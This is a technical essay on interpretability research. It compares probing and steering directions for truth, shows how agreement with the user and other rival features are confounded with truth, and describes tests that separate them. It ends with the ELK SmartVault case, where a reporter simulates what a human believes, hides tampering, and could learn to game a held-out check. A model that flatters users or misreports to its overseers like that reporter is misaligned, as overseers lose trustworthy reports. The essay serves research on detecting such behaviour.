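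For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, which average (0, 0) for false statements and (2, 6) for true ones. Within each class, the numbers vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The mean difference is (2, 6). The best probe divides each part of this difference by the corresponding variance, which gives (2/1, 6/25), or (2, 0.24). It puts almost all its weight on the first number, although the means differ three times as much in the second.

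| | Best probe direction | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, scaled to length 1 | (0.99, 0.12) | (0.32, 0.95) |
| AUROC, if the numbers are normally distributed | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Where a push of length 6.32 takes the average false statement | (6.28, 0.75) | (2, 6) |
| Distance moved along the mean difference | 2.70 | 6.32 |

The two directions are 65 degrees apart. Adding the mean difference to the average activation for false statements gives the average activation for true ones. Adding a vector of the same length along the probe direction instead moves the first number more than four standard deviations past the true average and barely changes the second. The probe would score this unusual activation higher than the average true statement. But if later layers respond only to movement along the mean difference, the push along the probe direction has only 43% of the desired effect.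 If they used only the first number, the probe direction would steer better, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the geometry.

In practice, steering seems to depend mostly on the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Probing worked best when $\lambda$ was close to the average variance within a class, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, AUROCs fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was about 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives directions much nearer the mean difference. For truthfulness, steering along a direction near the best probe shifted the margin between the correct answer and the best wrong one only 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did.

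They then repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the mean difference than those that worked best for probing. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer toward the truth at all. The 60 combinations share models and data, so they aren't independent confirmations, but the pattern is very consistent.

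Sadeghi and Becker could predict most of it by assuming, as in the example, that only movement along the mean difference matters:

$$\frac{S(\lambda)}{S(\Delta\mu)} \approx \frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\Delta\mu}}\,\cos(w_\lambda, \Delta\mu)$$

$S$ is the steering effect, and $a_\lambda$ and $a_{\Delta\mu}$ are the strengths at which the two directions produce the same side effect. Near the best probe, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong for the same side effect. Across the directions tested, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 or higher.

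Whether a direction in between steers best is less certain. For sentiment, such a direction beat the mean difference by 27% to 56%, but the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, although the separation between probing and steering remained.

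### A mismatch doesn't refute a probe

A probe can also fail to steer because its weights are mostly noise. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared error. If we describe the activations by directions along which they vary independently, the weight on each direction $v$ is

$$w_v = \frac{\text{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

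where $\text{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance with the target $f$, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along that direction, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights, which ordinary least squares sets to zero. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 1 with the target and a variance of 2, while another has a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without the penalty their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates the probe. With $\lambda/n$ at 0.1, the weights become 0.48 and 0.01.

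Emneby and colleagues found this problem in Llama-2-7B. They fitted probes to the birth years of 8,000 people, then took pairs of people and replaced one person's value along the probe direction with the other's. If the model used the direction, its answer for the first person's decade of birth should have moved toward the second person's. With the unpenalised probe, the error was 13.7, the same as without any intervention. A suitable penalty reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 they got from a direction trained to change the answer. So the model used a direction for birth year, and the unpenalised probe had missed it despite having the lowest prediction error on its own data.

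In Llama, the bad probe's error rose sharply on new data. In a small transformer trained on a simple random process, the bad probe still predicted better on new data than the penalised probe, but steering along the bad probe had virtually no effect. The theory covers probes that predict continuous quantities, so it may not apply exactly to most truth probes, which classify statements.

Probing and steering results can also disagree because of the choice of token. Luikham found that the last token of the prompt was the best place to compute directions for steering deception. A probe for spontaneous deception at that token had a balanced accuracy of 53%, compared with 93% for a probe on the tokens of the reply. Testing both methods at the same position would have made either the probe or the steering appear not to work.

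A mismatch in direction therefore doesn't refute a probe. If steering along a truth probe's weights doesn't change the model's answers, the next step is to try the mean difference from the same labelled statements, at several layers and tokens. If that also fails, the model probably doesn't use the feature for these answers, though the probe could still classify statements accurately.

### Carrying directions between models

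If two models represent truth in corresponding ways, a direction found in one should work in the other. Their activations have different dimensions, so researchers first fit a linear map between them, using the same unlabelled text in both models. Sadeghi and Becker carry the two kinds of direction from model A to model B differently:

$$\delta_B = M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B\to A}^\top\, w_A$$

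The forward map carries a steering direction $\delta$ from A's space to B's, because $\delta$ is a movement in activation space. A probe $w$ scores activations, so B's activations are translated back into A's space and scored there, which amounts to applying the transpose of the reverse map to $w$.

Probes carried to a second model kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of that model's own probe. Mean differences carried to the second model kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance. AUROC and steering effect also measure different things, and some of the loss may come from the maps between the models, which fitted the texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text.

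*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to suspect the maps. The team carried directions between 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. When the maps were fitted to ordinary questions, a carried direction for refusing requests had 54% of the effect of the second model's own direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the maps' data, without labels, raised this to 102%. On a set of science questions, a carried direction for scoring answers by correctness recovered 16% of the improvement from the second model's own direction, and 88% once the map's data included candidate answers. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect.

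Transfer between models is good evidence that a direction isn't a quirk of one model, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. Refusal directions transfer at least as well as correctness directions, and a shared bias toward likely text presumably would too. A transferred truth probe also depends on the labels it was trained on in the first model. If it agrees with a probe trained on the same labels in the second model, both may have learned the same feature, one that fits the labels but isn't truth.

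### Many directions, one behaviour

Successful steering has a similar limit. Suppose that in the two-number example, later layers use only the second number. Then adding (2, 6), (0, 6) or (−5, 6) changes the answer in the same way, although only (2, 6) is the difference between true and false statements.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version for small pushes. The change in the output scores is then approximately $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is a matrix recording how much each output score changes when each number in the activation changes. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

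$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Infinitely many vectors therefore steer equally well, so testing the output cannot identify which one represents the concept. But the matrix $J$ changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may change the output on another. Testing on varied prompts could rule out more candidates than the proof suggests.

Their experiments used five traits, including truthfulness, in two models. Adding a random direction at right angles to the steering vector changed the truthfulness ratings of the output by about 0.09 standard deviations, which they consider negligible. In one model, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had similar effects on the ratings, even though they pointed in largely opposite directions.

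These results are weaker evidence than they look, because two vectors will also get similar ratings if neither has much effect. The underlying output scores did change, and for truthfulness in the smaller model, adding the random direction moved them slightly further than the original steering had. In a separate test on familiar prompts, the difference in truthfulness ratings reached about 0.7 standard deviations, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to a noisy classifier.

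Still, Sadeghi and Becker report a case that is harder to dismiss. They transferred Qwen's direction for "unknown" into Gemma, where its cosine similarity with Gemma's own direction was −0.36. The transferred direction still made Gemma decline to answer 7% more of the questions it had been getting wrong with low confidence, compared with 18% more for Gemma's own direction and 1% more for a random one.

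### One direction, several behaviours

A single direction can also affect more than the behavior it is named for. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested a direction meant to stop Llama-3-8B from agreeing with whatever the user thinks. The direction was the average activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed. Most tests of such directions check only whether the model agrees less with users' opinions. Buchan had users take both sides of every topic, including factual ones. For example, one user thought the Earth was flat and another thought it was round.

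Before steering, the model agreed 93% of the time on topics where it tended to endorse both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better, and 96% of the time with correct factual statements. Steering reduced the first kind of agreement by 89% and the second by 14%. The direction wasn't specific to sycophancy, since the model also became less willing to affirm that the Earth is round. It still didn't suppress all agreement equally, as the gap between the two reductions was 75 percentage points, compared with about 7 for a random direction.

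Sycophantic and factual agreement occupied largely different subspaces of the activations, but the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both. A probe might therefore tell the two apart even where steering along this direction cannot target only one. The side effect on agreement with correct facts also depended on the prompt. When the prompt told the model to chat like a friend, weaker steering lowered this agreement by only 3 points. When Buchan replaced that instruction with a neutral one, the same steering lowered it from 100% to 70%.

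Models' self-ratings show the same lack of specificity. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) steered eight models along probes for four states, such as happiness and boredom, while asking each model to rate the state from 0 to 9. The rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 cases. Yet in only 9 of the 32 was the rating without steering more closely associated with the probe for its own state than with any other probe. In the two models where they tried random directions, four of the eight probe directions had a larger effect than any of the 20 random ones. A researcher who saw only the steering results for happiness could easily have believed that the probe and the rating both measured happiness.

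The clearest warning about truth directions comes from a direction that Marks and Tegmark derived from text that was neither true nor false, by comparing likely endings with unlikely ones. It was a poor truth probe on many datasets and did worse than chance on some, but it still moved answers toward "TRUE" with a strength of 0.70, nearly as much as the 0.77 for a direction derived from statements about cities. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it moved them more than the cities direction did (0.68 against 0.58). It was much weaker at turning true claims false, so the truth directions capture something that it does not. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it worked because likely claims about Spanish words are nearly always true, with a correlation of 0.95 between likelihood and truth.

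A steering vector computed from a probe's own labelled data also inherits its confounders. Suppose being true adds a vector $t$ to a statement's activation, and a rival feature such as compliance adds a vector $c$. If a share $q$ of the true statements and $1-q$ of the false ones have the rival feature, the mean difference is

$$\Delta\mu = t + (2q - 1)\,c$$

When the two features always coincide, $q$ is 1 and the vector is $t + c$. The $c$ term cancels out only when $q$ is 0.5. Steering with $t + c$ will change the answers even if the model bases them entirely on compliance. The probe and the steering experiment then agree because they share the same labels.

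### A steering result that would favour truth

Steering is evidence for a truth feature only if steering along a rival feature would have a different effect. Random directions can't test this, since they only show that the effect is specific to the chosen direction. A better control is a direction for the rival feature, such as Marks and Tegmark's likelihood direction. But they steered only on ordinary translations, where likelihood and truth nearly coincide. On negated translations, the correlation between the two is −0.89, because "does not mean" is often followed by the word's real meaning, which makes the statement false. Steering there along a likelihood direction should have no effect, or even the opposite effect, while steering along a truth direction should still work.

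Agreement needs a different test. Pushing "The Earth is round" toward "false" should make a model less willing to affirm it, whether the direction represents truth or agreement, so Buchan's test can't separate these two by itself. One could instead push the activations at the end of a statement toward "true", leave the later tokens alone, and ask about the statement in two ways:

| Question after the push | If the direction represents truth | If it represents agreement |
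|---|---|---|
| "Is the statement true?" | "Yes" becomes more likely | "Yes" becomes more likely |
| "Is the statement false?" | "Yes" becomes less likely | "Yes" becomes more likely |

Suppose the truth and agreement hypotheses start out equally plausible. Successful ordinary steering is about equally likely under either, so observing it barely changes their probabilities. But if the reversal in the second row has a probability of 0.8 under the truth hypothesis and 0.1 under the agreement hypothesis, observing it raises the probability of the truth hypothesis from 50% to 89%.

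These probabilities are invented. The reversal would not rule out every rival explanation, because the answer to the second question should also reverse if the direction represents what a character believes or what most people would say.

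## Tests that separate truth from its rivals

Asking whether a statement is false is a useful check on steering because steering toward truth should produce a different answer from steering toward agreement. The same idea underlies Schupbach's account of agreement among methods, in which a new method is valuable if it rules out an explanation that the earlier ones did not.

Harris (2025) sets out the formal conditions in *Robustness Reexamined*. Let $H$ be the explanation we hope is right, $H'$ a rival, and $E$ the matching results so far.

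1. $H$ and $H'$ would each explain $E$.
2. They compete, either because they can't both be true or because $H'$ would leave $H$ with nothing to explain.
3. A further test has a possible result $R$ that $H$ strongly predicts, while $H'$ strongly predicts that $R$ won't happen.
4. We run the test and get $R$.

In the earlier pollen example, inorganic particles provided such a test. They jiggled too, which collisions with water molecules could explain but a vital force in pollen could not.

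Schupbach measures how strongly a hypothesis explains a result with a number between −1 and 1:

$$\varepsilon(R, H) = \frac{P(H \mid R) - P(H \mid \neg R)}{P(H \mid R) + P(H \mid \neg R)}$$

In the earlier worked example, high agreement left it about equally probable that the methods track truth or a shared rival feature. Suppose a new test gives $R$ with probability 0.95 if they track truth and 0.05 if they track the rival. Then $P(H \mid R)$ is 0.95, $P(H \mid \neg R)$ is 0.05, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.9. Running the methods on another thousand ordinary questions would give an $\varepsilon$ of 0, because both hypotheses predict agreement equally well.

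Harris accepts the account for experiments like Perrin's but argues that it covers fewer cases than Schupbach thinks. Schupbach also applies it to computer models. Two models of an epidemic might both predict that some measure will end it. Even if the measure would work, that fact alone can't explain the models' results. The explanation must add that both models are adequate for detecting whether it would work, just as a person's weight explains the reading on a scale only if the scale works. Harris argues that the account doesn't apply at all when the models make incompatible assumptions about the epidemic, as they often do.

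Like experiments, a probe and CCS both measure a real object, the language model, so Schupbach's account fits the claim that they detect the same feature in it. But whether a log is suspicious is a fact about the world outside the language model. As with computer models, matching verdicts support the claim that a log is suspicious only if the language model also classifies such logs correctly, and ruling out rival features doesn't show that it does.

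### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so a questionnaire that seems to measure depression may be better at measuring anxiety. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two requirements. Different measures of depression should agree with each other (convergent validity) and differ from measures of anxiety (discriminant validity). *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) applies the second requirement to algorithms.

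To check both, researchers measure several traits with several methods and make three comparisons. First, two methods' scores for the same trait should correlate clearly above zero. Second, that correlation should be higher than the correlation between one method's scores for that trait and the other method's scores for a different trait. Third, it should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.

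In the invented example below, three methods score 1,000 unlabelled statements for truth, likelihood (how predictable the text is) and agreement with the user. The first method uses a probe with a separate direction for each property, the second uses CCS with contrast pairs worded for each, and the third asks the model a separate question about each. The table shows every correlation that involves a truth score.

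| | Truth, by probe | Truth, by CCS | Truth, by answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, by probe | – | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Truth, by CCS | 0.82 | – | 0.80 |
| Truth, by answer | 0.78 | 0.80 | – |
| Likelihood, by probe | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Likelihood, by CCS | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Likelihood, by answer | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Agreement with user, by probe | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Agreement with user, by CCS | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
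| Agreement with user, by answer | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The three truth scores agree well, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.82, and they are clearly distinct from likelihood. But the probe's truth score correlates slightly more with CCS's score for agreement with the user (0.83) than with CCS's truth score (0.82). Within each method, truth and agreement with the user correlate at 0.86 or more. The truth scores may therefore be measuring agreement with the user rather than truth.

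Real measurements also pass the first comparison more easily than the others. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) used three methods to measure six personality traits in language models that imitate users. On one dataset, two methods' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of 0.73. The correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of 360 tests, but only 68% of the tests passed all three comparisons. On two other datasets, creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the hardest traits to tell apart from the rest, while respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time.

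A failed comparison doesn't prove that the methods are bad. If the user is right about nearly every statement, even perfect measures of truth and of agreement with the user will correlate strongly. To find out which of the two the methods detect, we need statements that the user is often wrong about. There is a way to pick these out without truth labels.

### Assigning the rival at random

The truth about a question may be unknown while the value of a rival feature is known. Nobody may know whether a log is suspicious, but anyone can see what the user thinks of it, and an experimenter can decide what the user thinks. The test works as follows:

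1. Take 1,000 unlabelled logs and toss a coin for each.
2. If the coin lands heads, add to the prompt that the engineer on duty thinks the commands are suspicious. If it lands tails, add that the engineer thinks they are harmless.
3. Run the methods and record the majority verdict on each log.
4. Count how often this verdict matches the engineer's opinion.

The coin flip is independent of the commands, so the engineer is right about half the time, however many logs are suspicious. Accurate verdicts should therefore match the engineer's opinion on about 500 logs. If they match on 850, the methods are picking up the engineer's opinion instead of the truth.

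This result even limits how accurate the verdicts can be. Let $f$ be the share of verdicts that match the engineer. On the half of the logs where the engineer is right, every verdict could be right. On the other half, a verdict is right only if it contradicts the engineer, and only a share $1-f$ of all verdicts do that. The same reasoning works in reverse for a CCS probe that points the wrong way and mostly contradicts the engineer, so in general

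$$\text{accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \min(f,\, 1-f)$$

For $f = 0.85$ the limit is 65%, apart from sampling error. We have shown that the methods are unreliable on these prompts, even though we don't know the right answer for any of the logs.

Farquhar and colleagues assigned "Banana", "Shed" and Alice's opinion in this way, and they recommend such checks for future label-free methods. They scored each method against both the correct answers and the planted feature. Scoring against the planted feature requires no truth labels.

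Comparing the methods only with each other would miss the problem. The table shows what two error-free methods would do on these logs.

| What the two methods follow | How often they match each other | How often they match the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the truth | 100% | 50% each |
| Both follow the engineer | 100% | 100% each |
| One follows each | 50% | 50% and 100% |

Methods that share the rival still agree perfectly after we randomise it, so we need to compare their shared verdict with the coin. We should also include the logs on which the methods disagree. If one method follows the truth and the other follows the engineer, they agree only where the engineer is right. The truth and the coin always match on the logs where they agree, so those logs alone can't show which one a method follows.

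A stricter version runs every log twice, once with each opinion. The commands are the same both times, so if the verdicts differ, one must be wrong.

A failure doesn't always mean that a probe is faulty. An engineer's opinion is normally some evidence about a log, and the model can't detect that this one was chosen by a coin flip. If the opinion leads the model to represent the log as suspicious, even a perfect probe will follow the opinion. The verdicts are still a poor guide to the truth, but a better probe wouldn't fix that. Testing with a feature that nobody would treat as evidence, such as an extra word, makes it easier to attribute a failure to the method.

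Passing the test may not mean much if it is weak. Coston adopts the philosopher Deborah Mayo's principle that a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have found a flaw. Suppose the engineer's opinion decides the verdict on one log in ten, and the methods flag half of all logs as suspicious. The share flagged will differ by about 10 percentage points between the two groups of logs. A standard significance test would detect this difference about 89% of the time with 1,000 logs, but only about 17% with 100. A bland remark from the engineer may also have less effect than the emphatic opinions in real prompts.

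### Rivals that come with the text

Some rivals can be tested without a coin. One is negation, which reversed the scores of early-layer probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Adding "not" to a simple statement reverses its truth value, whatever it was before, so a probe that gives the same verdict on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is not in Canada" is wrong about one of them. Those early-layer probes tend to make this mistake, so we can detect it even on statements that nobody has checked.

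Other rivals are visible but hard to assign. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of their experiments, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) say that label-free methods did poorly on command logs partly because of features such as the length of an answer. It's difficult to make a log much longer without changing what the commands do.

Coston's method is designed for cases like this. It compares how well an algorithm predicts the rival with how well it predicts imperfect stand-ins for the real target. For an algorithm that helps a university choose applicants, the target is whether someone would thrive there, the stand-ins could be grades or later employment, and the rival could be gender or race. Let $L$ be the algorithm's prediction error on each outcome, after a correction that makes the errors comparable. The algorithm passes if

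$$E[L_{\text{rival}}] > E[L_j] \quad \text{for every stand-in } j$$

and the difference is statistically significant. In Coston's admissions example, the test established that the algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than gender, but it could not establish this for race. Coston treats such a failure as inconclusive, since the test may miss a difference that exists.

For logs, a stand-in for the truth might be whether the company later opened an investigation. If the methods' shared verdict predicts a log's length just as well as it predicts investigations, we have little reason to think that it tracks suspicious behaviour. However, this stand-in is a kind of label, and it misses suspicious behaviour that nobody noticed. Random assignment is better where possible because it doesn't require a stand-in.

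### Burns's hope of listing every rival

All of these tests require someone to think of the rival first. Suppose we give truth a probability of 0.4, the rivals on our list 0.4 in total, and rivals that nobody has thought of 0.2. Even if the test results rule out every rival on the list, the probability of truth rises only to 0.4/0.6, or 67%, because they don't rule out the rivals nobody has thought of.

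If truth-like features are as few as Burns hopes, a search that found them all would remove this problem. The search could find one feature that obeys the rules of logic, then look for another that obeys the same rules but is uncorrelated with the first, and continue until none are left. Choosing among $n$ candidates takes $\log_2 n$ bits of information. Burns guesses that one to three bits (two to eight candidates) would be enough, and thinks even ten bits (1,024 candidates) might be manageable.

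Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list is short, because models also represent the beliefs of many groups and famous people. Burns argues that a model has little reason to work out what Bill Gates would think of a random question unless the prompt mentions him. This seems plausible for Bill Gates, but less so for the views of whoever appears to be writing the text. The two sides disagree partly about how many such features are active at once, which researchers could measure.

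Burns suggests choosing from a short list of candidate features by testing them on questions that a very capable model can answer and people can't. A feature for "what a person would say" should give probabilities close to 50% on such questions, while a feature for what the model itself represents as true should give probabilities close to 0% or 100%.

A confident score from current methods doesn't show that the model has an answer. Canavan and colleagues tested their methods on Llama 3.1 70B with a mix of solutions to mathematics problems and political opinions that have no correct answer. They measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the mathematics. If every opinion got a middling score, nearly all of the variation would come from the mathematics. No method reached 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. Bootstrapped prompting ended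 up labelling all the liberal opinions as correct.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tests for this problem by including statements that are neither true nor false. Across 16 models, probes that had learned only to separate true from false performed worse and generalised less well than the alternatives, even with an added procedure for handling statements that are neither.

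The suggestion itself also has a problem, because people are sometimes confident and wrong, and the feature for what a person would say will then also indicate high confidence.

### The reporter that simulates a person

The SmartVault example centres on this case. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor, which works out what the camera will show, and a reporter, which answers people's questions using the predictor's internal state. They describe two reporters that could come out of training:

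- The **direct translator** finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The **human simulator** takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. The two give the same answers on every case that people can label correctly. If labelers ever make mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better because it reproduces them.

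One could try to separate a truthful reporter from one that simulates a person by varying what the person would believe. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool another, since the operator knows what happened and can supply the label. If the camera software has 100 weaknesses, the operator might exploit number 9 while the observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the observer will then fail. A reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all 100, will pass, but it will still be wrong when an AI exploits a weakness that no person would find.

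Another test, which requires no labels, looks for a side effect of simulating a person. Suppose plans with some harmless-looking property, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, often corrupt the camera. For these plans, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering, but a person, who doesn't see the connection, would assign 1%. Both assign a 1% probability to the vault really stopping the thief. The predictor therefore gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe. The human simulator has to explain all those safe-looking videos using the person's beliefs, under which tampering and a real success are equally likely.

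| Reporter | Tampering | Thief stopped | Both together | Both, if they were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |

In the human simulator's answers, tampering and success almost never occur together, because either one is enough to explain the video. The direct translator's answers don't have this pattern. We can check for it using only the reporter's answers on many plans, without knowing what happened in any of them.

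Christiano and colleagues don't think this solves the problem, because a reporter trained to pass such checks could simulate a person, predict which correlations the check will examine, and adjust its answers. That objection is strongest if the check is part of training. It is weaker if researchers hold the check back until training ends, but the problem returns if they keep using it to choose between reporters.

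### Many reporters and random subsets

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the SmartVault report, held a contest for solutions and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes one that trains several reporters and gives each a random subset of the predictor's activations. The idea is that some subsets might contain enough information to translate directly but not enough to simulate a person, which would force the reporters given those subsets to be honest.

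As a counterexample, simulating a person may require far less information than direct translation. Direct translation might need ten particular parts of the predictor's state, while simulation needs only the predicted video, which can be recovered from any one of ten other parts. If each reporter receives each part independently with probability one half, its chance of getting all ten parts for translation is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Its chance of getting none of the ten that reveal the video is the same, so only about one reporter in a million could translate but not simulate. These numbers are invented, and a real predictor could be more favorable to the proposal, but the proposal depends on an unchecked assumption about how the predictor stores information.

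Selecting the reporters that agree with the rest makes things worse. In this example, the honest reporter disagrees with all the others whenever a person would be fooled, so this selection would discard it. The Alignment Research Center points out that requiring agreement can help only if some of the reporters are already direct translators. If training favours a particular kind of human simulator, requiring agreement favours it further.

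### Disagreement as an alarm

Disagreement has a more modest use. As a practical measure, Christiano and colleagues suggest training varied reporters and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering, even if all the others report that the diamond is safe. A human simulator typically errs by reporting what a person would believe. If one reporter gives a worrying answer that a person would not have given, it has probably used information that a person lacks, so its answer should get more weight than it would in a majority vote.

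The alarm needs only one good reporter, but it can still fail if the same causes shape all the reporters. If each of ten reporters independently has a 10% chance of being a direct translator, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them is. If the same preference for simple solutions makes all ten alike, the chance stays at 10%. This is why Christiano and colleagues would vary the training data, the design of the reporters and the way of penalising unwanted solutions, as well as the random starting point.

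False alarms add up too. If each of the ten reporters wrongly reports tampering on 1% of safe plans, and these errors are independent, about 96 of every 1,000 safe plans will set off the alarm. Somebody has to investigate each of these plans, and some investigations may be inconclusive.

Christiano and colleagues warn that the alarm stops working if training rewards any reporter for giving worrying answers or for being different for its own sake. Some contest entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. But a reporter can earn that reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Such reporters would disagree constantly, regardless of what had happened to the diamond.
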